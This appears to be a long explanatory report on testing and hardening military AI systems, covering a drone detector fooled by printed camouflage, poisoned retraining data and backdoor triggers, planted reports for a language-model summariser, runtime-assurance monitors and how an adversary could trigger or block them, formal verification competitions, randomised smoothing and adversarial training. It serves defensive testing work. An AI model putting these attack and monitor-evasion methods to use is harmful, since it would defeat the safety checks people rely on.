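Rolling back to an earlier version is the fastest technical remedy, but it suits faults introduced with the latest version, such as from a poisoned batch of data. It may help an enemy who keeps records of what worked against older versions.

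The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose that the thermal camera misses 20 per cent of the covered tanks and that either sensor can raise an alert. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss a tank in 0.70 × 0.20 = 14 per cent of cases. But with false-alarm rates of 3 per cent for the ordinary camera and 4 per cent for the thermal one, about 7 per cent of empty scenes trigger an alert. The assumption that the misses are independent is also doubtful, because a thick tarpaulin blocks heat as well as light.

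In this example, the developers decide to retrain the detector, and commanders restrict its use in low sun until the new version is ready. Training on attacked images, known as adversarial training, has improved robustness in laboratory experiments, but the testers must still measure its effect on this detector.

### Checking the repair

The red team has collected 1,200 images of the printed tarpaulin. The testers give half of them to the developers and keep the rest. If they handed over everything, they could not tell in a later test whether the detector recognises covered tanks or has memorised those pictures.

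The testers then rerun the baseline and the old attacks on version 8. They also give the red team two more weeks and a full description of the repair, so it can design an adaptive attack.

| Test | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found in ordinary images | 92% | 91% |
| False alarms on empty ground | 3% | 5% |
| Tanks missed under the original print | 70% | 22% |
| Tanks missed under new prints designed against version 8 | Not applicable | 45% |

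The 22 per cent figure is a fair measure of how well the old attack still works, but the 45 per cent figure is a better guide to what an enemy could achieve after learning about the repair. Version 8 forces the attacker to start again and makes success less likely, but the weakness remains. Its additional false alarms may be a serious burden for a headquarters with few analysts.

Training also involves random choices, and the manual warns that developers may get different models from the same training data. The testers can ask the developers to train version 8 three times. If the three models miss 22, 24 and 23 per cent of the tanks, the improvement probably comes from the new images. If they miss 22, 41 and 60 per cent, the developers may have been lucky with the first model, and the next routine retraining could undo the improvement.

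### Release, monitoring and retesting

Version 8 goes into service with the model card that the manual requires, a short document describing the model's abilities, limitations and measured performance. Operators might read on this detector's card that when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon, the absence of an alert doesn't mean that the ground is empty.

Monitoring a detector is difficult because operators notice its false alarms but not the vehicles it misses, which are its worst errors. Each week, analysts therefore search 500 images chosen at random from those in which the detector found nothing. They normally find three missed vehicles, but one week they find eleven, nine of them in a district where snow has just fallen. The software can also track changes in the images and in the detector's confidence scores, which may reveal a problem before the analysts do.

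The manual requires programme managers to define in advance what will trigger a new test. For the detector, the triggers might include a new version, a new camera or data feed, a change in enemy camouflage, or more than eight missed vehicles in the weekly sample. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* also counts every redeployment to a different operational environment as a trigger. A small update may need only a night of automated tests, while a move from desert to forest calls for new flights and a new red-team campaign.

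### Runtime assurance

Testing always leaves some faults undiscovered, so engineers also try to limit the damage they can do. Runtime assurance works best when they can define a safety limit in physical terms, as with a driverless truck that must stop before it reaches an obstacle. The sequence is as follows:

1. The AI model proposes a command, such as "continue at this speed".
2. A separate, simpler monitor calculates where the truck would be if it carried out the command.
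3. The monitor checks whether the fallback would still have enough room to stop the truck safely.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the monitor blocks it and hands control to the fallback, which brakes in a straight line.
5. The fallback keeps control until the truck meets fixed conditions for handing it back, and the system records the event for the developers.

Timing decides whether this works. The truck needs a distance of

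d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the braking rate. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, it needs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres. At 20 metres per second, it needs 60. If the monitor can reliably detect obstacles only 30 metres away, the truck must stay below about 13.6 metres per second, or 49 kilometres an hour, however good the AI model is.

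Engineers can test the monitor and fallback more thoroughly than the model because both are simpler. The monitor shouldn't depend on the same camera as the model, however, or one corrupted image could mislead both. The monitor also gives an adversary a new target, since making it detect obstacles that aren't there can stop a convoy without touching the AI model. Red teams should therefore try both to trigger the fallback needlessly and to prevent it from acting.

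Runtime assurance is less useful for the drone's detector. A monitor can pass unfamiliar-looking images to an analyst, but the detector can miss a tank without breaking any physical limit that the monitor could measure.

### How retraining gives an attacker a way in

After the snowfall, the developers want to retrain the detector on 5,000 new images from the front. The enemy may have staged some of those scenes. Retraining every week instead of once a year would let him try one trick after another, without waiting months to find out whether each one worked.

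Systems that learn during operation are the most exposed. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* warns that such learning can put a system into untested states and increases the risk of cyberattack. Manual 5000.101 requires a strategy to keep data encountered in operations from harming the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prescribe one.

A sensible precaution is to hold new images back until someone has checked where they came from and how they were labelled. The developers can then train two copies of the detector, one with the new batch and one without, and compare them on the independent test set. Suppose both find 91 per cent of all vehicles, but the copy trained on the new images finds only 61 per cent of those behind reed screens, compared with 84 per cent for the other. The developers should then look closely at every new image that contains reeds.

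This comparison cannot find a backdoor unless the test images contain its trigger. It also fails if the testers have added images from the same front to the independent set, because the enemy has then influenced the test too. The testers need some images from places the enemy cannot influence, such as their own ranges. The enemy's latest camouflage keeps working while all these checks are running. The developers also need to keep old versions of both the data and the model, so that they can discard a poisoned batch and retrain from the last clean collection.

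### How fast the cycle can run

Weapons development is usually far slower than AI development. In June 2025, the GAO found that 79 major US defence programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. Software can be updated much faster. Schmidt and Guertin (2025) point out in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Navy has updated combat software on ships during a deployment.

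The X-62A, a modified F-16, is a well-known example of rapid change in military AI. DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School had AI agents fly it, and in September 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Pilots on board could switch the AI off but never needed to during the dogfights.

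The human opponent tested the agents' tactics hard by trying to outfly them. DARPA's public account mentions no attempt to falsify their sensor data, poison their training or attack the AI in any other way. The X-62A tests therefore show that a well-equipped team can change flight-critical AI software quickly without an accident, but they provide no evidence of how well such software would withstand an adversarial attack.

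The X-62A team also had specialist engineers, safety pilots and an aircraft designed for experiments, which most programmes lack. Schmidt approved Manual 5000.101 as Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In September 2025, he and Guertin wrote that many of the office's most experienced civilian testers and contractors were being forced out. DOT&E now plans to study which skills were lost in the recent cuts. It also lists software integration and data analysis as expertise testers need for AI-enabled systems.

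### What the Pentagon's manual leaves out

On paper, Manual 5000.101 requires most of a continuous test cycle. Testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue during operations. Testers must help monitor fielded systems, detect drift promptly, and support ways of returning systems to an earlier version or a safer mode.

But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which includes language models. It was to be updated once test procedures for these had matured. As written, the manual covers the drone's detector but not the headquarters' summariser, and it would not have covered the X-62A's agents, which learned to fight largely through reinforcement learning. It does, however, tell testers to plan for hallucinations, the false or meaningless content that generative models sometimes produce.

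No later version had changed this by the summer of 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, with entries up to 10 July 2026, still dates the manual 9 December 2024 and shows no amendment. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, published two months after the manual, also left the problems of testing generative AI to future releases. In March 2026, DOT&E announced plans to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals, but gave no date for new rules on generative AI. Language models still fall under the Pentagon's general testing rules, but these don't specifically address planted instructions or a model that its supplier replaces every few months.

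The manual may not firmly guarantee testing, even for the systems it covers. A board set up under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy can waive testing requirements that are not in statute, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The strategy also calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for a red-team campaign and a second round after repairs.

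### The March 2026 request for a common test system

The Pentagon has tried to close part of the gap with technology. On 11 March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a notice called MYSTIC DEPOT. They asked companies for an evaluation harness and a set of benchmarks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, 2026). The harness is software that connects to any supplier's model, runs tests on it and reports the results in a standard form. The benchmarks are shared tasks with fixed scoring rules, based on government work at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels.

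The notice calls for continuous monitoring that takes in new models and evaluates them automatically. The harness must also work on networks with no outside connection, simulate poor communications in a repeatable way, and run adversarial prompts and other attack patterns. Experts are to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, to see whether the combined teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone" (quoted in Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). For the summariser, that could mean checking whether officers using the model spot a planted report more often than officers who read all forty reports themselves.

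Such a harness would be most useful for the repetitive parts of the cycle. When a supplier replaces a language model, testers could run every old attack on the new one within hours. But replaying stored attacks is only regression testing. Automated tools can vary their attacks to some extent, but somebody has to keep developing new ones. The notice also asks for "gaming resistance", presumably because suppliers who know the questions can train their models to answer them. Companies had until 24 March, less than two weeks, to respond.

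### British and NATO requirements

The British Ministry of Defence issued its own rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. This directive on dependable AI covers a system's whole life, including safety and security, and makes designated senior officers in each defence organisation responsible for the ethical use of AI. Compared with the American manual, it focuses more on accountability and less on how to carry out operational testing.

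NATO's principles are more general still. Under the AI strategy that the allies adopted in October 2021, each application should have a clearly defined use and be tested for safety, security and robustness within that use throughout its life. Users should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revised strategy of July 2024 aims for a shared AI testing network across the alliance, drawing on test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for new technology. National forces and procurement agencies still do most of the testing.

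Because a model is tested for a defined use, allies that share it cannot simply adopt each other's test results. If Britain has tested a detector over European farmland, Norway can reuse the automated tests and the record of old attacks, but it needs its own images, range trials and limits on use for the Arctic. Sharing that record is risky, because it would be as useful to an enemy as to an ally.

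## What mathematical proofs and statistical bounds can guarantee

Range flights and red-team campaigns test a model under some of the conditions it may meet. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody thought to test. A statistical bound puts an upper limit on how often a model fails on inputs drawn at random. How useful either is to an armed force depends on whether the set, or the random draw, resembles what an enemy will do.

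### How a proof about a neural network works

Neural-network verification starts with a written property, which consists of a precondition that defines a set of inputs and a postcondition that the output must meet for every input in that set. For the drone's detector, the precondition might allow any picture whose pixel values each differ from those of a given photograph of a tank by at most two brightness levels, and the postcondition might require "tank" to keep the highest score. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input in the set meets the postcondition, or to find a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

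The set contains far too many pictures to try one by one, so the verifier calculates bounds on the output instead. A tiny network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many modern networks consist largely of sums and ReLUs. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores that the two neurons can't both be large at once.

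The verifier therefore splits the inputs into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, then h₂ is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, then y = b − a, which is also at most 1. Since y is below 1.5 in both cases, the property holds for every possible input. If the property had required y to stay below 0.8, the verifier would have found the counterexample a = 1, b = 0.

The best current tools combine bounding and splitting in this way, a method known as branch and bound. They can face a huge number of cases because each ReLU neuron can be on or off. A network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. Tight bounds let a verifier rule out large groups of cases at once, but not always. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every instance quickly.

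### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural-network version consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing where the other aircraft is and how both are moving, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system issues the one with the lowest score.

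Because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, engineers can write sensible rules about them. One rule is that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers wrote ten such rules. They checked four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2026, three tools could settle all 186 cases within 116 seconds per case, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to 47. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds, but never splits the problem into smaller ones, settled only 92.

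A counterexample here is an encounter in which a network breaks a written rule, even if no collision follows. Engineers still have to judge whether each counterexample matters, and they can add those that do to the regression tests for the next version.

### What the 2025 and 2026 competitions could handle

Researchers compare verifiers every year on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools completed the 2025 contest. Thirteen took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that runs on a graphics processor, won in both years. It settled 2,575 cases in the main track in 2025 and 3,164 out of 3,373 in 2026. The organisers added new groups of cases between the two contests, so the increase is only a rough sign of progress.

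The following selection shows the winner's 2026 results.

| Task | Network size | Numbers in the input | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a four-rotor drone's controller | 275 parameters | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a slightly moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
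| Traffic signs with altered pixels | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs with altered pixels (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for a small text classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16, a long-studied image classifier. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard the proof will be. The tool settled every case for VGG-16 but left nine open for traffic-sign networks about 80 times smaller. Difficulty depends largely on how many neurons can switch on or off within the permitted set of inputs. Some of the VGG-16 cases change a single pixel, which leaves most of the network undisturbed. One group of competition problems is deliberately made harder by rewriting a network so that more neurons can switch but its outputs stay the same.

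The competition task closest to the drone's detector uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one to make verification manageable. The images are 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition video frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. The gap is even wider for language models, which have many billions of parameters, compared with 138 million for VGG-16.

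Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for one such network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and for 66 per cent a verifier could also prove that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel value would alter the correct label. Training the same design to withstand changes of up to eight levels reduced ordinary accuracy to 57 per cent and provable accuracy to 35 per cent. Networks trained without regard to provability commonly label more than 95 per cent of these pictures correctly. An armed force would have to value the guarantee very highly to accept a detector that makes so many errors when it is not under attack.

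Verifiers are programs and have faults too. In 2026, the competition's organisers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one such error, on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 cases settled, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

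In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Testers should therefore be careful about transferring a proof from the full-size detector to the compressed copy on the drone, which is, strictly speaking, a different network and needs its own proof.

### Randomised smoothing

For models too large for a verifier, researchers have another way to obtain a guarantee. Randomised smoothing treats the model as a sealed box. A computer adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and returns the label that wins the most votes. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how large a change this vote can withstand. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at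 least p (greater than one half) on a noisy copy, then no change smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

An attacker who changes the picture by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof relies on the overlap between the old and new clouds, which is large when δ is small, so a small change can shift the vote only slightly. In the worst case, the boundary between two labels is perpendicular to the direction of the move, and the winning label's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ). It reaches one half, where the label could lose the vote, when δ equals σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

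With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their colour values. If each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. That is larger than the certified radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover even this one-pixel change.

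If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a picture with 150,528 values, each value can move by only 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.0017 within the certified radius of 0.64. That is less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. If a printed tarpaulin covers 4,000 pixels, or 12,000 values, and changes each value by 0.3, the distance from the original picture is 0.3 × √12,000 ≈ 33, about fifty times the certified radius. The detector may still recognise the tank after a change that large, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

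Adding more noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius. Doubling σ to 1 would double it if p stayed the same, but vehicles are harder to recognise through heavier noise, and if p fell to 0.7, the radius would shrink to 0.52. Testers also have to estimate p from a sample. To claim a p of at least 0.9 with 95 per cent confidence, they need roughly 920 of 1,000 noisy copies to produce the same label. Even if 100,000 copies all produce the same label, testers can claim a radius of only about 1.9 at σ = 0.5 with 99.9 per cent confidence.

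The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model, so the drone would have to compute the vote in flight. At ten frames a second and 1,000 noisy copies per frame, its computer would run the detector 10,000 times a second.

### How many trials a statistical claim needs

Ordinary statistics can cover real vehicles in real weather, which no verifier handles directly. Suppose an army will accept a driverless truck's emergency braking only if it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of emergencies. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

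0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if they allow one failure. For a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995 trials without a failure.

These figures are manageable for a product tested once. If the developers release a new version every month and each needs its own evidence, the testers need 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials a year. A test range running 20 trials a day would need about 180 days to complete them. Reusing last month's results saves time, but it assumes that retraining has not changed the behaviour under test, which is what the trials are meant to establish.

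Repeating the test for each version also weakens the claim. If all twelve versions had a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 46 per cent. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence in the whole year's decisions can demand 546 clean trials from each version, or 6,552 a year. The test also often fails good systems. A truck with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time.

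The trials must be independent and represent the emergencies the truck will meet. Three hundred stops on the same dry track in one afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones, and so are 300 consecutive frames of a drone's video.

### Why an adversary breaks the statistical bound

The calculation assumes that conditions arise by chance. Suppose the truck stops reliably except on downhill stretches of loose gravel, where one emergency in 200 occurs. The failure rate is 0.5 per cent, so the claim that it is below 1 per cent is true. An enemy who discovers the weakness can spread gravel on a slope and make the truck fail every time. More random trials would only measure the 0.5 per cent more accurately.

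A red team can supply the trials instead. If 299 attacks drawn at random from its repertoire all fail, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that attacks from this repertoire succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. They can't extend the claim to an enemy who invents a new technique or adjusts an attack after seeing earlier attempts fail.

The verification contest provides a small example of how sampling misses rare failures. SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such verdicts as unsound. In 2025, the organisers counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox under the stricter of their two scoring rules, compared with seven for the other six tools combined.

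A proof covers every input in a defined set, including the worst one, so an enemy gains nothing by choosing among them. To get around the proof, the enemy must use an input outside the set.

### The gap between the written property and the mission

Most proofs about image models show only that small changes to a particular picture will not change its label. If the detector already labels a camouflaged tank as a bush, a verifier may be able to prove that it will keep doing so under every small change. Testers therefore count only pictures that the model labels correctly, as in the 66 per cent figure for CIFAR-10. That figure is an average over a set of test pictures, so it applies to future pictures only if they resemble that set, which is the same assumption that random sampling relies on.

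Camouflage also changes an image far more than the proofs allow. The imaginary tarpaulin altered each colour value by 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels, while the more demanding CIFAR-10 proofs allow eight. Testers cannot solve this by enlarging the permitted set to include tarpaulins, because a set that allows every value to change by 76 levels also includes pictures in which the tank has almost vanished, and no detector should report a tank in those.

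Some researchers write properties in physical terms instead. The indoor-object task in the 2026 competition covers a camera that moves forwards or backwards, or turns. Of the 100 properties, 93 were proved, but typical movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in a microsecond.

Another approach puts a second network in front of the model to generate the pictures. In one competition task, the generator produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks whether the classifier recognises every version within a certain range. Six tools settled all 72 cases, 64 of them with a proof. A similar generator for nets and tarpaulins would make the property much more relevant to the drone. The proof would still cover only camouflage that the generator can draw, and the enemy could use other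 kinds.

The gap is wider for text. A competition task called safeNLP starts with sentences such as questions to a medical chatbot. Its designers reword each sentence in several ways and turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They draw the smallest box containing all the lists, and the verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Many points in such a box may correspond to no sentence that anyone could write, so the counterexamples are hard to interpret.

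The proofs are also hard to apply because they protect against rewordings of a known sentence, and a forged intelligence report about troops at a bridge isn't a rewording of a true one. It may be well written and correctly formatted, and measuring the distance between texts can't distinguish it from an honest report. Headquarters staff can expose it through procedures for checking where it came from.

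Nobody has yet precisely defined the property that a proof would have to establish for models that advise on the use of force. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They mainly use "verification" in the arms-control sense of checking that states keep their promises. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement exists for AI models. Their argument also applies to testing, because a verifier needs a precise postcondition, and "does not escalate" isn't one. Fujimoto and Benz want humans to keep oversight until states agree on formal definitions of what a model must not do.

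### Where narrow proofs are useful

These objections apply much less to small controllers. A controller may have only five or six inputs, such as speed and distance, and engineers can often say what it must never do. The property can then cover a whole operating range instead of small regions around sample pictures. In one 2026 competition task, each property covered every state of a system within fixed limits, and the best tools settled all 12 cases, half of them with a proof.

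Sasaki and colleagues report on a separate competition, with four tools and 12 tasks, for verifying controllers that act repeatedly on a moving vehicle. In one task, a car whose cruise controller is a small neural network follows another car, which suddenly slows down. The gap can start anywhere from 79 to 100 metres. For five seconds, it must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres in total at the starting speed. The verifier calculates the range of commands the network could give, then the range of positions and speeds the cars could reach a tenth of a second later, and repeats the calculation from that range. Small overestimates accumulate with each step, so a proof can fail even when the car is safe.

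The same method suits the simple fallback in runtime assurance. If engineers can prove that the monitor always hands over control in time and that the fallback then stops the truck, the guarantee holds whatever the enemy has done to the AI model, and nobody has to define every picture that might fool the camera. But the monitor needs reliable measurements of its own.

Proofs for small networks also fit a monthly release schedule better than range trials do. The full set of 186 ACAS Xu checks takes at most six hours of computing, and testers can rerun it on every new version without flying anything. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends formal methods, which include these proofs, as a complement to physical testing.

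Physical testing remains necessary because each proof depends on assumptions about the world. In another task that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a system related to ACAS Xu advises a pilot to climb or descend, on the assumption that the other aircraft holds a steady horizontal course, which a hostile pilot may not do. The truck's fallback also depends on an assumption about its brakes. If gravel halves the braking rate, the stopping distance at 10 metres per second grows from 17.5 metres to 30. Engineers can put the lower rate into the property and prove the design again, but only after someone, perhaps on the red team, has recognised that gravel could affect braking.

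## Laboratory experiments on attacking and hardening recognition models

Verifiers can prove little about a full-size detector facing realistic changes, so developers usually attack the model, train it on the attacked pictures, and measure whether it has become harder to fool. Researchers have done this in laboratories for about a decade, mostly by editing digital pictures. Their results give a fair idea of the benefits and drawbacks of one round of hardening.

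### Training a model on its worst cases

In adversarial training, developers look for weights that keep the loss low even on the most damaging version of each training picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss. E is the average over the training data. The attacker chooses the change δ from a permitted set S to maximise the loss, and the developers choose θ to minimise the average of that maximum loss. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, S usually contains every change that shifts each colour value by at most eight brightness levels.

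Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual settings. One training step goes as follows:

1. The computer takes a batch of training pictures and gives each one a random change within the permitted eight levels.
2. It calculates the gradient and moves every colour value by two levels in the direction that raises the loss.
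3. It pulls back any value that is now more than eight levels from the original.
4. It repeats the last two operations until it has taken ten attack steps.
5. It adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered pictures, or on a mixture of altered and original ones.

Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original and the random change makes it 123. The attack might move it to 125, then 127, then 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

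If training brought the worst-case loss for a picture close to zero, no permitted change to the picture could fool the model. But ten attack steps only approximate the worst case. Mądry and his co-authors checked the approximation by restarting a similar attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, although it is not a proof of the kind a verifier produces.

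The hardened CIFAR-10 model labelled 46 per cent of the test pictures correctly under white-box attack, and 64 per cent when the attacker had to calculate the changes on a different model. An ordinary model's accuracy falls to about zero under a white-box attack of the same size, so adversarial training provides some protection.

### What hardening costs

Bartoldson and colleagues report that a training step takes about nine times as much computation when every picture is attacked ten times. Hardened models also benefit from more parameters and far more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so the team trained its best model on 300 million pictures made by image generators.

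Developers can save computing power in adversarial training by attacking each picture with a single step, but this training sometimes collapses. The model learns to resist the one-step attack and loses its resistance to stronger ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded, with a robust accuracy of about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. The only method in the comparison that did better took several attack steps and needed several times the computation. A military programme that retrains every month on a tight budget would therefore have to test each new version for collapse with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

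Hardening also makes models worse at recognising unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 hardened models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Models hardened against changes of up to eight levels lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, models hardened against changes of up to four levels lost an average of 8.5 points. These figures are approximate because about half of the comparisons used a related design when nobody had published a score for the exact one.

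A loss of eight percentage points would be serious for the drone's detector. If it found 92 of every 100 vehicles before hardening, it would find 84 afterward, even when the enemy attempted no attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often commanders expect attacks and how much hardening reduces the attacks' success rate.

### The best scores so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores hardened models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures a model still labels correctly under those attacks. The following table shows the most robust models that Bunzel found on the leaderboard in July 2026.

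| Collection | Permitted change | Robust accuracy | Same model without attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest models on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer, a design that relates all parts of an image to one another, for five times as long as the previous record holder. Their model came close to the CIFAR-10 robustness record with 75.0 per cent and lost less accuracy on unaltered pictures, scoring 95.8 per cent.

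Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 thus rose from 46 to 75 per cent in about seven years, but further gains may be slow. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off near 90 per cent. People shown the attacked pictures also agreed with the original labels only about 90 per cent of the time, because some pictures no longer looked like the original object. Part of the remaining gap is therefore a fault in the benchmark. The team estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take 25,000 leading AI processors about 3,000 years. Better training methods could reduce that requirement, which is too large to meet by buying more processors.

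These scores also give little indication of how a model would handle changes as large as the imaginary tarpaulin's. Hardening a model against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others, so developers worried about printed patterns have to train the model on them and then test it outdoors.

### How defences passed their tests and then failed

Adversarial training looked unattractive in its early years because many other defences promised better scores with fewer resources, but most of those scores were wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences with claimed white-box robustness, all accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the pictures that fooled the model. The researchers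 broke six of these completely and one partially.

One of the defences replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. This made the model's output change in jumps, which a gradient can't describe. Combined with adversarial training, the defence seemed to keep 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and his colleagues ran the model as usual but substituted a smooth approximation for the jumps when they calculated the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent that adversarial training achieved alone.

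Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture before passing it to the model. Its developers had called an attack on the full range of random changes "computationally impossible". Athalye and his co-authors averaged the gradient over many random changes, the method that had produced the toy turtle, and reduced accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero. They also defeated filters such as image compression by calculating the gradient as if the filter did nothing.

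The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not push either defence's scores below what its developers had claimed. The researchers also listed signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons. Testers can look for all of these signs without knowing how the defence works.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
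| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | The many-step attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well |
| Random search finds pictures that fool the model where the gradient attack finds none | The gradient is misleading the attacker |
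| An attack without any limit on the change fails on some pictures | An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed |
| Allowing much larger changes does not raise the success rate | The attack isn't using the freedom it has |

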